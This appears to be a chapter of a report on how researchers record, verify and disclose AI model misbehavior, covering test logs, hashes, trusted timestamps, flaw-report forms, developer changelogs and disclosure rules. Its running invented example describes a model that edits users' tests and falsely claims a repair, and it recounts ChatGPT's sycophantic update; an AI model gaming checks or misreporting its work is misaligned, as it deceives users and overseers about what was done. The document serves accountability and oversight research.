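A tester should save both the model name the program requested and the identifier the service returned with each answer, because the two can differ. In April 2026, Aleksandr Churilov tested five models for *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the study of invented software packages. Churilov requested one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, through the alias "deepseek-chat", but responses from the same period carried the identifier "deepseek-v4-flash". Churilov could therefore warn readers that the model may have changed during the run or shortly afterwards.

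OpenAI's system fingerprint also belongs in the record when the API returns one. According to *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), researchers can use it to detect a change but not to go back to the old configuration.

Chat apps often show only a label for the model. *A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* warns that these labels are not verified model identifiers, so it describes what it tested as interfaces. For an app, the record should also cover the type of account, since stored memories and custom instructions can affect answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* put the same 61 questions to ChatGPT in December 2024 and August 2026, both times without an account, which kept memories and custom instructions out of the comparison.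 The account holder's age can also matter, as the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens showed.

Each request needs its own timestamp because an update can go live in the middle of a test. The timestamp also needs a time zone. For example, 8 p.m. on 2 March in San Francisco is 4 a.m. on 3 March in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the team writes "2 March" and the developer's logs use UTC, the developer may search the wrong day.

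The record should include the tester's region because a service may behave differently between countries. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small study of the medical search tool OpenEvidence, answers to searches from the United States agreed more closely with clinical guidelines than answers to searches from elsewhere.

The settings include temperature and the limits on output length and reasoning. The software-engineering guidelines recommend reporting default values too, because developers can change them later. The safest approach is to save each request exactly as the program sent it. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper partly attributed Claude Haiku 4.5's low error rate to a mode called extended thinking, but Churilov withdrew that explanation after finding that the program had never turned the mode on.

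The team should keep the full text of its prompts, including the system prompt and any files it attached, and a description of every tool the model could use. *GUEST* (2026), a guide to AI tools for literature reviews, reports that the software-engineering guidelines also call for researchers to publish the complete list of tools with their definitions. If the team works through a coding tool, it should also record that tool's version, because an update can add thousands of characters of hidden instructions.

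Finally, the record should include the number of attempts and every output, even refusals and errors. In Churilov's study, GPT-5.4-mini refused or returned no usable code for about 32% of prompts. Of the five models, it had the highest error rate as a share of packages mentioned (5.0%) but the lowest as a share of all answers (2.2%). Readers need to know how many answers were refusals to understand this reversal.

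Saving complete outputs, not just totals, also lets a team correct its own mistakes after the model has changed. In November 2026, Churilov rechecked the package names in the April answers, this time against the live package registries. Every model's error rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented packages dropped from 1,394 to 1,098, mostly because 189 of them came from correct code that used a real package under a different name.

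### The flaw report form

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws to developers and others affected. The table compares the details above with Longpre and Appel's summary of the form's contents in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

| Information in the form | Details that help others check the finding later |
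|---|---|
| The system | Requested name, returned identifier, product, account type and region |
| Timestamps | The time of each request, the date of the notice and the dates of later re-runs |
| The flaw and how to reproduce it | Exact prompts, settings, tools and grading code |
| How often the unwanted output appears | The number of attempts and every output, including refusals and errors |
| Policies the flaw violates | A dated copy of each policy |
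| Tags that help set priorities | None |

A developer who receives the form wants to know how serious the problem is and whom it affects, and can usually still examine the affected system. Someone who reads the paper a year later may have only the record. A team can fill in the form and attach the record to it.

A form sent with the notice can't include what happens afterwards, so the team has to add the developer's reply and any re-runs to its own record. The team should also save the developer's relevant policies and help pages, which may change, as OpenAI's did during the dispute over ChatGPT for Teens.

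### A completed record

Here is what the team in the invented example might have saved. The model's name and the details are also invented.

| Item | The team's record |
|---|---|
| Requested name | example-2-2026-01-15 |
| Returned identifier | The same name with every answer; no configuration code |
| Product and account | The developer's API, with an ordinary paid account |
| Time | 2 March 2026, 13:05 to 16:40 UTC, with a time and request identifier for each attempt |
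| Region | Toronto, Canada; no server region chosen |
| Settings | Temperature 1 and medium reasoning (both defaults); at most 8,000 tokens per answer |
| Prompts | The team's system prompt, the repair request and the broken program, in full |
| Tools | Reading files, writing files and running tests; no web access |
| Attempts | 200 with an answer, plus 3 that ended in server errors |
| Outputs | 12 edited the tests and claimed a repair, 171 repaired the program and 17 admitted failure |
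| Grading | A script compared the tests before and after; two people read the 12 cases and 40 others |
| Notice | 9 March, by email: the behavior, the prompts, the 12 answers, their request identifiers and the planned publication date |
| Developer's reply | 11 March: it thanked the team and did not mention a change |
| Re-run | 20 April, with the same name, identifier and settings: 0 of 40 attempts |

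From this record, the team could write in its paper: "Through the developer's API, example-2-2026-01-15 edited the tests in 12 of 200 attempts on 2 March 2026, the last date we saw the behavior. The first date we did not see it was 20 April 2026 (0 of 40 attempts), six weeks after we notified the developer."

Forty attempts without the behavior are too few to rule out the original 6% rate, so the sentence leaves open whether the developer fixed anything. It would still be true if the behavior came back in May.

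It also avoids saying that the model "tends to cheat". A checklist by Michaelov and colleagues separates claims about how a system behaved at one time from claims about its general traits. A general claim depends on the system being stable and open to outside checks, which is rarely true of a hosted model.

A team that tested an app may have no model identifier to report, but it can still state which dates its claim covers. *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* gives the names that six chatbots displayed, the Chinese city where the researchers used them and the test dates, 24 June to 12 July 2026. It limits its conclusions to that period.

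### An order of work

The team in the example ran one test, gave notice and did a single re-run six weeks later. With the same notice and publication dates, it could have learned more from this schedule:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 March | Run the test and save the raw logs |
| 3 March | Collect a baseline with reworded and control prompts |
| 6 March | Collect the baseline again |
| 7 and 8 March | A second team repeats the test |
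| 9 March | Send the notice |
| 16 March, 6 April, 20 April and 1 June | Re-run the test |
| 7 June | Publish |

The baseline is collected early because nobody can collect it after the model changes. For long tests, *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends mixing in a few identification questions every day or every few thousand requests, in case the model behind the service changes partway through.

The second team should use its own account and computer, and preferably write its own grading script. If both teams use the same faulty script, they will get the same wrong answer. The second team should also work without seeing the first team's results, so that it doesn't grade unclear cases to match them.

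Waiting for a second team delays the notice and leaves users exposed. A delay of a few days may be acceptable when a model edits tests. If a model is revealing people's home addresses, the first team should notify the developer immediately and ask the second team to start the same day.

The team should choose the re-run dates before it sends the notice. Otherwise it might keep testing until the behavior disappears, or stop as soon as it reappears, and report whichever result makes the better story. Churilov committed to a written plan before checking the live package registries, and recorded 20 later changes to it with dates and reasons. If the team has to move a re-run, it can record the change in the same way.

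Regular re-runs also help date a change. In the original example, the behavior was last seen on 2 March and first absent on 20 April, a gap of 49 days. Suppose the new schedule shows it on 8 and 16 March but not on 6 April or later. The gap is then 21 days, and the developer's changelog may list only one release in that period. The re-runs also show that the behavior continued for at least a week after the notice. Each re-run has to be large enough that the behavior would probably appear if it were still present.

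Unplanned re-runs can still be useful when a developer announces an update. Lopes, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Commit Messages in the Age of Large Language Models*, studied how well ChatGPT describes changes to code. While they were writing the paper, OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on 30 January 2023. The researchers repeated some of their prompts and reported that the problems they had found apparently remained.

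### A study that gave the operators no notice

Sometimes researchers have good reason not to notify the company they are studying. *Real Money, Fake Models*, the audit of shadow APIs, found 17 of these unofficial resellers, whose services appeared in 187 research papers. From September to December 2025, the researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the resellers.

Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to a set of questions. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers.

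The researchers did not tell the resellers about the audit, to avoid influencing what they were observing. A reseller that knew could have sent the researchers' requests to the genuine model while still giving other customers a substitute. The researchers did inform the official developers.

The researchers also declined to credit the audit for the shutdown of four resellers. Two had closed while the measurements were under way. Anonymous individuals run most of these services, so closures may be common anyway.

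Under this approach, the resellers' customers also kept paying for models they may not have been getting. Such a downside would usually be harder to justify when a developer's model misbehaves by accident, because the developer can repair the model and has reason to do so, whereas a reseller that knowingly substitutes a cheaper model has reason to hide it. A team can also keep its notice from affecting its measurements of a developer's system by finishing the baseline before notifying the developer.

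### Holding back some test prompts

Withholding some reworded prompts helps a team spot a narrow fix, but it can make the developer's repair worse. How much worse depends on which prompts the team withholds. Suppose the team has 60 code-repair requests, 15 in each of four programming languages. If it withholds all 15 in one language, the developer may never learn that the model misbehaves in that language. If it withholds five from each language at random, the developer still gets 40 examples covering all four, and the team keeps 20 for its own checks.

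The team can also release the withheld prompts in stages. If some still trigger the behavior on 20 April, it can send ten to the developer, which then has 48 days to improve the repair before publication. The team keeps the other ten for its re-run on 1 June.

Another option is to give the withheld prompts to an independent organization. The developer could ask it to test a proposed repair and report only the misbehavior rate for each language. This would show the developer in which languages the model still misbehaves without revealing the wording of the prompts.

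None of these arrangements keeps the prompts completely secret, because running a prompt sends it through the developer's servers. The developer could find the prompts by searching its logs for the team's account. The team should therefore describe them as prompts it left out of the notice, not as prompts the developer has never received.

Prompts may become less useful for later tests once they are public. Churilov reused questions that other researchers had published in January 2025 so that the results could be compared with theirs. Some of the 2026 models may have been trained on those questions, which could have lowered their measured error rates. Churilov acknowledges this possibility and that the study had no new set of questions to check for it.

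When the behavior is dangerous, the team should send the developer everything that could help. The team can still write new wordings to test the fix.

### How hashes and trusted timestamps work

During a dispute, a developer may ask whether the team changed its evidence after the event. The team can answer with a cryptographic hash of its files, the same kind of code that Replicate uses to label model versions. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different code. For example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

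A hash has no date, so the team also needs a trusted timestamp:

1. The team computes a hash for each file of prompts, settings and answers.
2. It lists these hashes in one text file and computes the hash of that list.
3. It sends this last hash to a timestamp authority, an organization that attaches the current time and signs the result with a secret key.
4. The team stores the signed timestamp with its files.
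5. A reader later recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the authority's public key.

If everything matches, the files existed in this form at the time on the timestamp. The authority never sees the files. Each file has its own hash on the list, so the team can show a reader the 12 bad answers and keep the other 188 private, and the reader can confirm that the 12 were on the original list.

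The timestamp doesn't show that the model wrote the answers. A dishonest team could have invented all 12 on 2 March and timestamped them that evening. It could also have timestamped several sets of results and later revealed the most convenient one. Including the hash in the notice makes the second trick harder, because the team has to choose one hash before the developer replies, and the developer has a copy of it.

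Hashes can also show that withheld prompts weren't changed after the notice. The team publishes the hash on the day of the notice and the prompts later, so anyone can check that they match. Someone could guess a short, predictable prompt and confirm the guess by computing its hash, so the team should add a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it.

Churilov published the hash of the plan for the November check, so readers can confirm that the public copy is the same file. They have to take Churilov's word for the date, because it comes from the clock on Churilov's computer, as the paper acknowledges. A trusted timestamp would have let readers verify independently that the file existed by that date.

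### Evidence that the answers came from the model

Other kinds of evidence can link saved answers to the developer's system, but most of them need someone else's help.

| Evidence | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | The files existed by a certain date | Who or what wrote the answers |
| Independent witness or second team | Other people got the same behavior from the service | Whether they made the same mistake or colluded |
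| Developer's logs | The developer's servers sent these answers | Whether the logs are complete and unaltered |
| Signed responses | The developer's servers sent these answers, and anyone can check this | Which weights, system prompt and filters produced them |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights were running | Whether the hardware and its maker are trustworthy |

A witness who watches the team's screen can't tell whether the program is contacting the developer or replaying stored text, so it is better for witnesses to use their own computers and accounts. They also need to act before the system changes, so recruiting them after a dispute begins is usually too late.

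The developer's logs are most convincing when they support the finding, because the developer would probably prefer the finding to be wrong. If they contradict it, readers may wonder whether the logs are complete. A developer could reduce this doubt by regularly timestamping hashes of its logs, before it knows which entries will matter.

A saved record of an encrypted API session can't prove to an outsider where an answer came from. The encrypted connection lets the team verify that it is talking to the developer's server, but both sides of an ordinary session hold the same secret keys, so the team could have fabricated the record.

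A signed response would solve this problem. The developer's server would sign the request, the answer, the time and the model identifier with a key that only the developer holds. Readers could then check the signature without asking the developer, even years after it retired the model. The developer could still be wrong or lie about which model produced the answer.

Hardware attestation provides stronger evidence: a secure processor computes a hash of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs it. *Real Money, Fake Models* suggests that researchers who don't need the most capable models use openly released ones, either on their own computers or on hardware that supports attestation, to remove doubt about which model answered.

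For most findings, a research team can realistically arrange a complete record, a timestamp and a second team without the developer's cooperation.

### Storing sensitive evidence

Once the team has the evidence, it has to decide what to publish and where to keep the rest. Churilov's study shows how this can go wrong.

On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent a list of nonexistent package names to the security team of PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, and to the security company Socket. All five models had recommended these names, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of all five. The next day, the list was mistakenly published in the study's public code repository and an open archive, where people downloaded it 20 times. This ended the planned private notice period after one day.

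Churilov noticed the mistake on 23 July and removed the list from the current version of the repository in August, but older versions still contained it. On 7 November, Churilov removed it from the repository's entire history and restricted the archived files. By then somebody else had made a public copy of the repository, and that copy still contains the list.

The leak had no visible effect on attacks. Within about six months, people registered 1 of the 104 names still on the corrected list and 24 of 2,178 names that Churilov had never published, or about 1% of each. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest effect.

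Cleaning up the repository broke older references to it. A code repository identifies each saved version, called a commit, by a hash that depends on its files and on the previous commit, so removing a file from an old commit changes the identifiers of that commit and all later ones.

A versioned deposit avoids this problem. An archive such as Zenodo gives each version of a dataset its own permanent identifier, plus a general one that leads to the latest version. Churilov could restrict the files in the affected version without changing the other versions or their identifiers. A paper should therefore cite a specific deposited version instead of a commit.

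Separating sensitive files from public ones before the first upload is safer still. The team in the invented example could publish its prompts, settings, counts, grading code and list of hashes, and restrict any answers that contain personal data or dangerous instructions. The software-engineering guidelines recommend publishing full logs only if researchers can protect privacy and confidentiality. A reader who later gets access to a restricted file can check it against the public hash.

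Restricted access also has to last. Churilov handles requests for the raw model responses by email, so access depends on one person keeping the file and answering messages. Churilov now acknowledges that the responses were not in an access-controlled archive, contrary to earlier versions of the paper. A university or archive could store a copy and handle requests under published rules, even if the researcher moved on.

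### Repeating the test on an open-weight model

A team that ran an open-weight model itself can preserve the model along with the evidence for its finding. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the model, and to store a copy if the license allows, because the publisher may update or withdraw the file. They also recommend reporting the hardware and software used. A reader can use the file's hash to confirm that a later download is identical.

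Even an identical file may give different answers. According to the software-engineering guidelines, small numerical differences between runs can lead a model to choose different words, even at temperature zero. Readers should therefore compare how often the behavior occurs rather than check whether answers match word for word.

If the finding is about a closed model, the team can still run the same evaluation on an open-weight model on the same day, which gives later readers a fixed point of comparison. Suppose the open-weight model edits the tests in 30 of 200 attempts in March 2026. Two years later, a reader gets 27 of 200 from the same weights and 0 of 200 from the developer's current model. The reader then knows that the evaluation can still trigger and detect the behavior, so a broken grading script doesn't explain the 0 of 200.

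Readers can also use the open-weight model to study the behavior in ways that a hosted model doesn't allow. They can remove the system prompt, change one tool at a time or examine what happens inside the model. The results could suggest why the closed model edited the tests but wouldn't confirm it, because the two models may do the same thing for different reasons.

Like a test on any other model, however, the open-weight results can neither confirm nor refute the closed model's 6% rate.

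The comparison is closer when a company hosts an open-weight model and the team downloads the same weights. If the downloaded copy also edits the tests, the company's system prompt and filters can't be the only cause. If it doesn't, the company's instructions, tools or lower numerical precision may have caused the behavior, or the company may have been running different weights. Readers would still need the answers the team saved to find out what the hosted version did in March.

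## What developers disclose about changes, and proposals for more

Only the developer can tell a research team what it changed in a model and when, even if the team keeps perfect records of its own tests. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a survey of how much of this information developers disclose. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven companies that host models.

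### How the scorecard works

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety tests, plus four that apply only to hosts. One rater answered them using public documents and ordinary API access, and saved a passage from the source for each score. Where a page had changed, the rater looked up archived copies from one to twelve months earlier. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but didn't score the companies again, so it isn't known how often two raters would have agreed.

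Abraham and Bucknall don't report letting developers contest their scores before publication, which could have caught some mistakes. They did search again for counterexamples wherever every developer had scored zero. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) let ten developers contest their scores in this way. All ten replied, and eight disputed at least one score.

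On average, the developers earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI earned the most (23 of 37) and Meta the fewest (8), partly because Meta's API was behind a waitlist for some of the study. A low score means outsiders couldn't find the information. Abraham and Bucknall stress that it isn't evidence of misconduct, and a low-scoring developer may keep excellent private records.

### What the nine developers publish

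| Information | Developers that publish it |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Safety test results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that users can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in how an existing version behaves | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such | 2 of 9 |
| The snapshot that each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
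| The exact snapshot used in safety tests | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Abraham and Bucknall write that four of the nine developers disclose behavior changes, but the score printed beside their text is three, so the correct count is uncertain. Two of the nine don't run a comparable chatbot, so only seven could name the model snapshot behind theirs.

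Developers announce new models and prices more reliably than changes to models already in use. But someone checking a finding mostly needs to know about changes to the existing model. In the invented example, the team wants to know whether its snapshot's behavior changed between 2 March and 20 April. If the developer's changelog has no entry for those weeks, the team can't conclude that nothing changed, because at least five of the nine developers don't document such changes.

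Published safety test results are also hard to compare with outside findings. OpenAI reported GPT-5's results under the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers use dated names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI's report doesn't match the two sets of names, so an outside team that measures more misbehavior than OpenAI did can't tell whether it tested the same snapshot.

Anthropic is the one developer that names the snapshot it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. Anthropic says it tested the final release of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest among several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. Such a figure can be a sensible estimate of the worst case, but a customer who tests the released model shouldn't expect to reproduce it.

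### Developers' own accounts of changed behavior

Some of the most useful records of model changes come from developers explaining their own mistakes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the main steps in releasing and withdrawing the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT too eager to agree with users. OpenAI released the update between Thursday 24 April and Friday. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

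From these dates, a researcher who tested ChatGPT on the Saturday can tell that the new version was in use, while one who tested on the Monday could have reached either version. But OpenAI did not publish the wording of Sunday's edit or an identifier for the withdrawn version, so outsiders can't recreate what users saw that night.

OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones. Such announcements would help researchers date a change, but if written in ordinary language they may not identify the snapshot.

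xAI made a promise about system prompts a few weeks later. On 14 May 2025, somebody edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorization, and Grok began making claims about violence against white people in South Africa. xAI explained the cause within two days, The Decoder (2025) reported. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the company said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that people could comment on every change.

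In July 2025, xAI blamed a system prompt for antisemitic answers by Grok. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that a line in that prompt was missing from xAI's published prompt history. xAI was updating the history by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when the company deploys it. Until a developer does this, its model may still have received a line that is missing from the archive.

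The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared five developers in November 2025. Anthropic published the system prompts for its Claude app and logged changes to them, including four updates for Claude Sonnet 3.5. xAI published Grok's prompts. The institute found no published prompts for the main systems of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. It also noted that Anthropic's published text omits descriptions of the model's tools.

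In 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products, so it is unclear whether xAI still publishes its own. Anthropic's archive goes back to July 2024, so a reader who doubts an old finding about the Claude app can often find the prompt from that period, but not the filters in use at the time.

### Identifiers that outsiders could check

A written changelog depends on someone deciding that a change is worth mentioning. Content hashes, like the ones on Replicate's hosted versions, avoid this. Abraham and Bucknall cite Replicate as proof that other companies could offer them too.

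A hash covers only the files that went into it. If a business adds its own system prompt or filter outside Replicate's package, the hash stays the same while the product's behavior changes. Users who can't download the package also have to trust Replicate to run the version the hash identifies.

Signed responses and hardware attestation, described in the previous section, would provide stronger evidence of which system produced an answer, but they do not cover every part of that system.

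| Method | What a reader could confirm | What could change unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The package has the same contents as before | Prompts, filters and routing outside the package |
| Signed response | The developer stated that this version gave this answer | Any part that the statement omits or gets wrong |
| Hardware attestation | A particular machine loaded this software and these weights | Filters, routers and search tools on other machines |

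A developer could cover more of the system by returning a separate hash for each part with every answer. Suppose the team in the example receives four hashes on 2 March, for the weights, the developer's hidden instructions, the safety filter and the routing rules. On 20 April, only the filter's hash is different. The team would know that the weights had not changed, and would check whether the filter had blocked any of its 40 attempts.

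The developer could publish these hashes without revealing its weights or filters, since nobody can work backward from a hash to a large file. Unless secure hardware produced the hashes, outsiders would still be relying on the developer's word that they were accurate. But if the developer signed each set of hashes, a false claim would leave lasting evidence that a court or a former employee could expose.

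As with OpenAI's system fingerprint, the team could use these codes to detect a change but not to restore the old system.

### How cloud companies record repairs on their own servers

Companies that run other software on their own servers have also had to decide whether to disclose repairs that customers can't see. The main public catalog of security flaws gives each one a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. For years, cloud companies disclosed a flaw in their own servers only if customers had to do something about it.

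In June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Toward greater transparency* that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. Microsoft tags these entries so that customers can filter them out. Google Cloud made a similar commitment, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*.

In 2026, Google Cloud was still listing CVE identifiers for flaws that it had already fixed and that required no action from customers. On 13 July, its *Security bulletins* included one such flaw, rated critical, in BigQuery and two other services that could let one customer take over another's code repository. Another bulletin that day described a medium-severity repair without listing a CVE identifier, so the CVE catalog doesn't include every repair that the company discloses.

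Customers usually can't see a version number for software that runs on a provider's servers, so cloud providers identify versions by date. Google Cloud describes another critical flaw as affecting versions "prior to September 11, 2026", the day it installed the repair. AWS (2026) did the same for a service that runs AI agents. Its bulletin covers the service before 31 July 2026 and describes the check AWS added on its servers. In it, AWS also thanks the two people who reported the flaw. An AI developer could describe a repaired model in the same way.

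### Could model misbehavior receive a CVE identifier?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, apply to the organizations that assign CVE identifiers, which often include the affected product's vendor. An organization may not refuse an identifier solely because the product runs in the cloud or uses AI. It should also disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm, even if nobody else has to act.

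Several of the CVE Program's other rules would help with findings about models:

- A record should identify the affected versions or dates and the repaired versions.
- Discontinued products should receive identifiers too, so a vendor can't avoid a record simply by retiring a version.
- When a vendor disputes a flaw, the record can carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation, which keeps the finding and the objection together.

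The CVE Program covers only flaws that affect security, for example by giving an attacker more access. The 2023 method for extracting ChatGPT's training data might qualify, since it exposed people's contact details. A model that edits its own user's tests probably wouldn't, because no attacker gains anything. The program also advises against counting ways around "inherently imperfect" detection methods as vulnerabilities, which could exclude many techniques for getting past a safety filter.

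Researchers would therefore need to record most misbehavior elsewhere, such as in the developer's changelog or a shared database of AI flaws. They could still copy the format that cloud companies use.

### What European rules require

The EU AI Act requires documentation, transparency and monitoring for general-purpose AI models. A Code of Practice sets out measures for meeting these requirements, including how developers report updates. According to Abraham and Bucknall, these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word.

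The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on how much computing a modification takes, but it mainly concerns further training. A new system prompt or filter takes very little computing, even if it completely removes a reported behavior. A developer that repairs a model this way therefore gets little guidance on whether it must record the change. Any record it keeps for regulators may also be of no use to readers unless someone publishes it.

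### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these vague words with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty. Their example thresholds are only illustrations.

| Trigger | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores or refusals shift past a threshold, or a new dangerous ability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
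| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | The developer changes a system prompt, filter, router, tool or similar part | Log the change publicly within a set time |

The proposal's capability trigger could easily have missed the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI's test results mostly looked good and none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. A drift trigger would have had a better chance of catching it, since the model's tone changed across many kinds of conversation. The component trigger would have required OpenAI to log Sunday's edit to the system prompt.

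The triggers work less well for a narrow fix made by retraining. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 reported prompts until it stops editing tests. The model's general abilities don't change, and only 20 of the 10,000 prompts in the drift test get noticeably different answers. The change would probably not meet either threshold, and new weights aren't on Abraham and Bucknall's list of components. The published test would no longer reproduce the misbehavior, and the developer would have no duty to disclose the change. Requiring developers to add a log entry whenever they release new weights under an existing model name would close this gap.

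Developers could also game the thresholds by tuning a model to the test prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, but they expect this to only reduce the problem. A developer could split a large change into several small ones that each stay below the threshold. To prevent this, drift should be measured from the last version the developer documented, not from the previous day's.

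Abraham and Bucknall expect developers to resist because of the extra work, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to report changes. Those products change far less often than a chatbot's filters, so the comparison shows that reporting rules can work, but not that AI developers could follow them with little work. The component log would probably take the least work, because software could add an entry each time the developer deploys a new prompt or filter.

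Attackers could also use a public log to learn when to look for weaknesses in a new filter. But an entry can give the date and name the part that changed without describing how that part works, and attackers can already detect many changes for a few cents. Since developers would have a set time to report a change, they could still install an urgent repair overnight and log it later.

### Permission to run and publish tests

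A reader who wants to check a finding also needs permission to test the model. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking (running standard tests on a model). Only Cohere explicitly forbids it. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think those clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking.

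The count of six may overstate how many would object to an ordinary research team, which isn't building a competing model when it measures misbehavior. The one case Abraham and Bucknall describe involved direct competitors. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Still, a cautious university lawyer might advise a team not to rely on a generous reading of the terms.

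Abraham and Bucknall recommend a safe harbor, a legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set time.

If researchers had to notify the developer before testing, the developer could treat the researchers' accounts differently or fix the behavior before anyone had measured it. Requiring notice within a set period after testing ends would avoid both problems and still give the developer time to protect users.

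Developers might worry that a competitor would pose as a researcher to collect answers for training its own model. A limit on the number of requests would help, since a team can measure a misbehavior rate with a few hundred attempts, which is usually far too few to train a competing model. The ban on commercial purposes may be too strict, because it could exclude paid auditors and security companies. Lawmakers could instead require everyone who claims the protection to publish their results.

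### A dated fix notice

A log entry that says "safety filter updated" gives a date but doesn't tell readers which finding it affects. A fix notice would make the connection. In the invented example, the developer might publish this:

"Before 2 April 2026, example-2-2026-01-15 sometimes edited users' tests and claimed to have fixed the program. A research team reported this to us on 9 March. On 2 April we added a filter but did not change the weights. In our own tests, the behavior occurred in 11 of 200 attempts before the filter and 0 of 200 after."

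The notice would give the date of the change, which the team could only place within the 49 days between its two tests. The developer's rate of 11 in 200 would also support the team's rate of 12 in 200, and readers would know that the weights might still produce the behavior without the filter.

Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 filter already contains most of this information and the company's reasons for considering the behavior routine. Other developers could also publish a notice without conceding that the problem was serious.

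A developer may not know which update removed a behavior, particularly after general retraining. In that case, it can give the last date its tests showed the behavior and the first date they didn't, as the researchers would.

The developer can publish the notice on the same day as the paper to avoid warning attackers, or after an agreed deadline if the paper never appears. A developer could make a repair look better than it is by testing only the reported prompts, but the team could test the repair with the prompts it had withheld.

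### Keeping the reported configuration

Resolving some disputes requires retesting the old system. To make that possible, the developer could preserve the whole reported configuration, not just the weights, until an agreed date, such as two years after publication.

Storing a copy offline until somebody needed it would cost much less than keeping every old version in service. One copy would also serve every report about the same configuration. A large developer may receive thousands of reports, many of them mistaken, so it could limit the duty to reports with saved answers and a planned publication date.

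Storing a model with a known flaw creates some risk of theft or misuse, but the developer already has to protect its current weights, and an offline copy doesn't expose users to the flaw. If outside access would be too dangerous, an independent laboratory could run the team's prompts on the developer's premises and report the results.

The developer should make the copy when it receives the notice, before starting a repair, and send the team a hash of it. If the developer makes the copy later, it could preserve the repaired system by mistake and then conclude that the finding was wrong. Even a prompt copy might not match the tested system exactly. In the example, the team ran its test on 2 March but gave notice on 9 March, so the developer would need its own logs to check whether anything changed in between.

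Some products also depend on things the developer doesn't control. If a model searches the live web, the developer can't preserve the web as it was in March, but it could save the pages the search tool returned during the reported attempts. A later tester could then give the old model the same pages.
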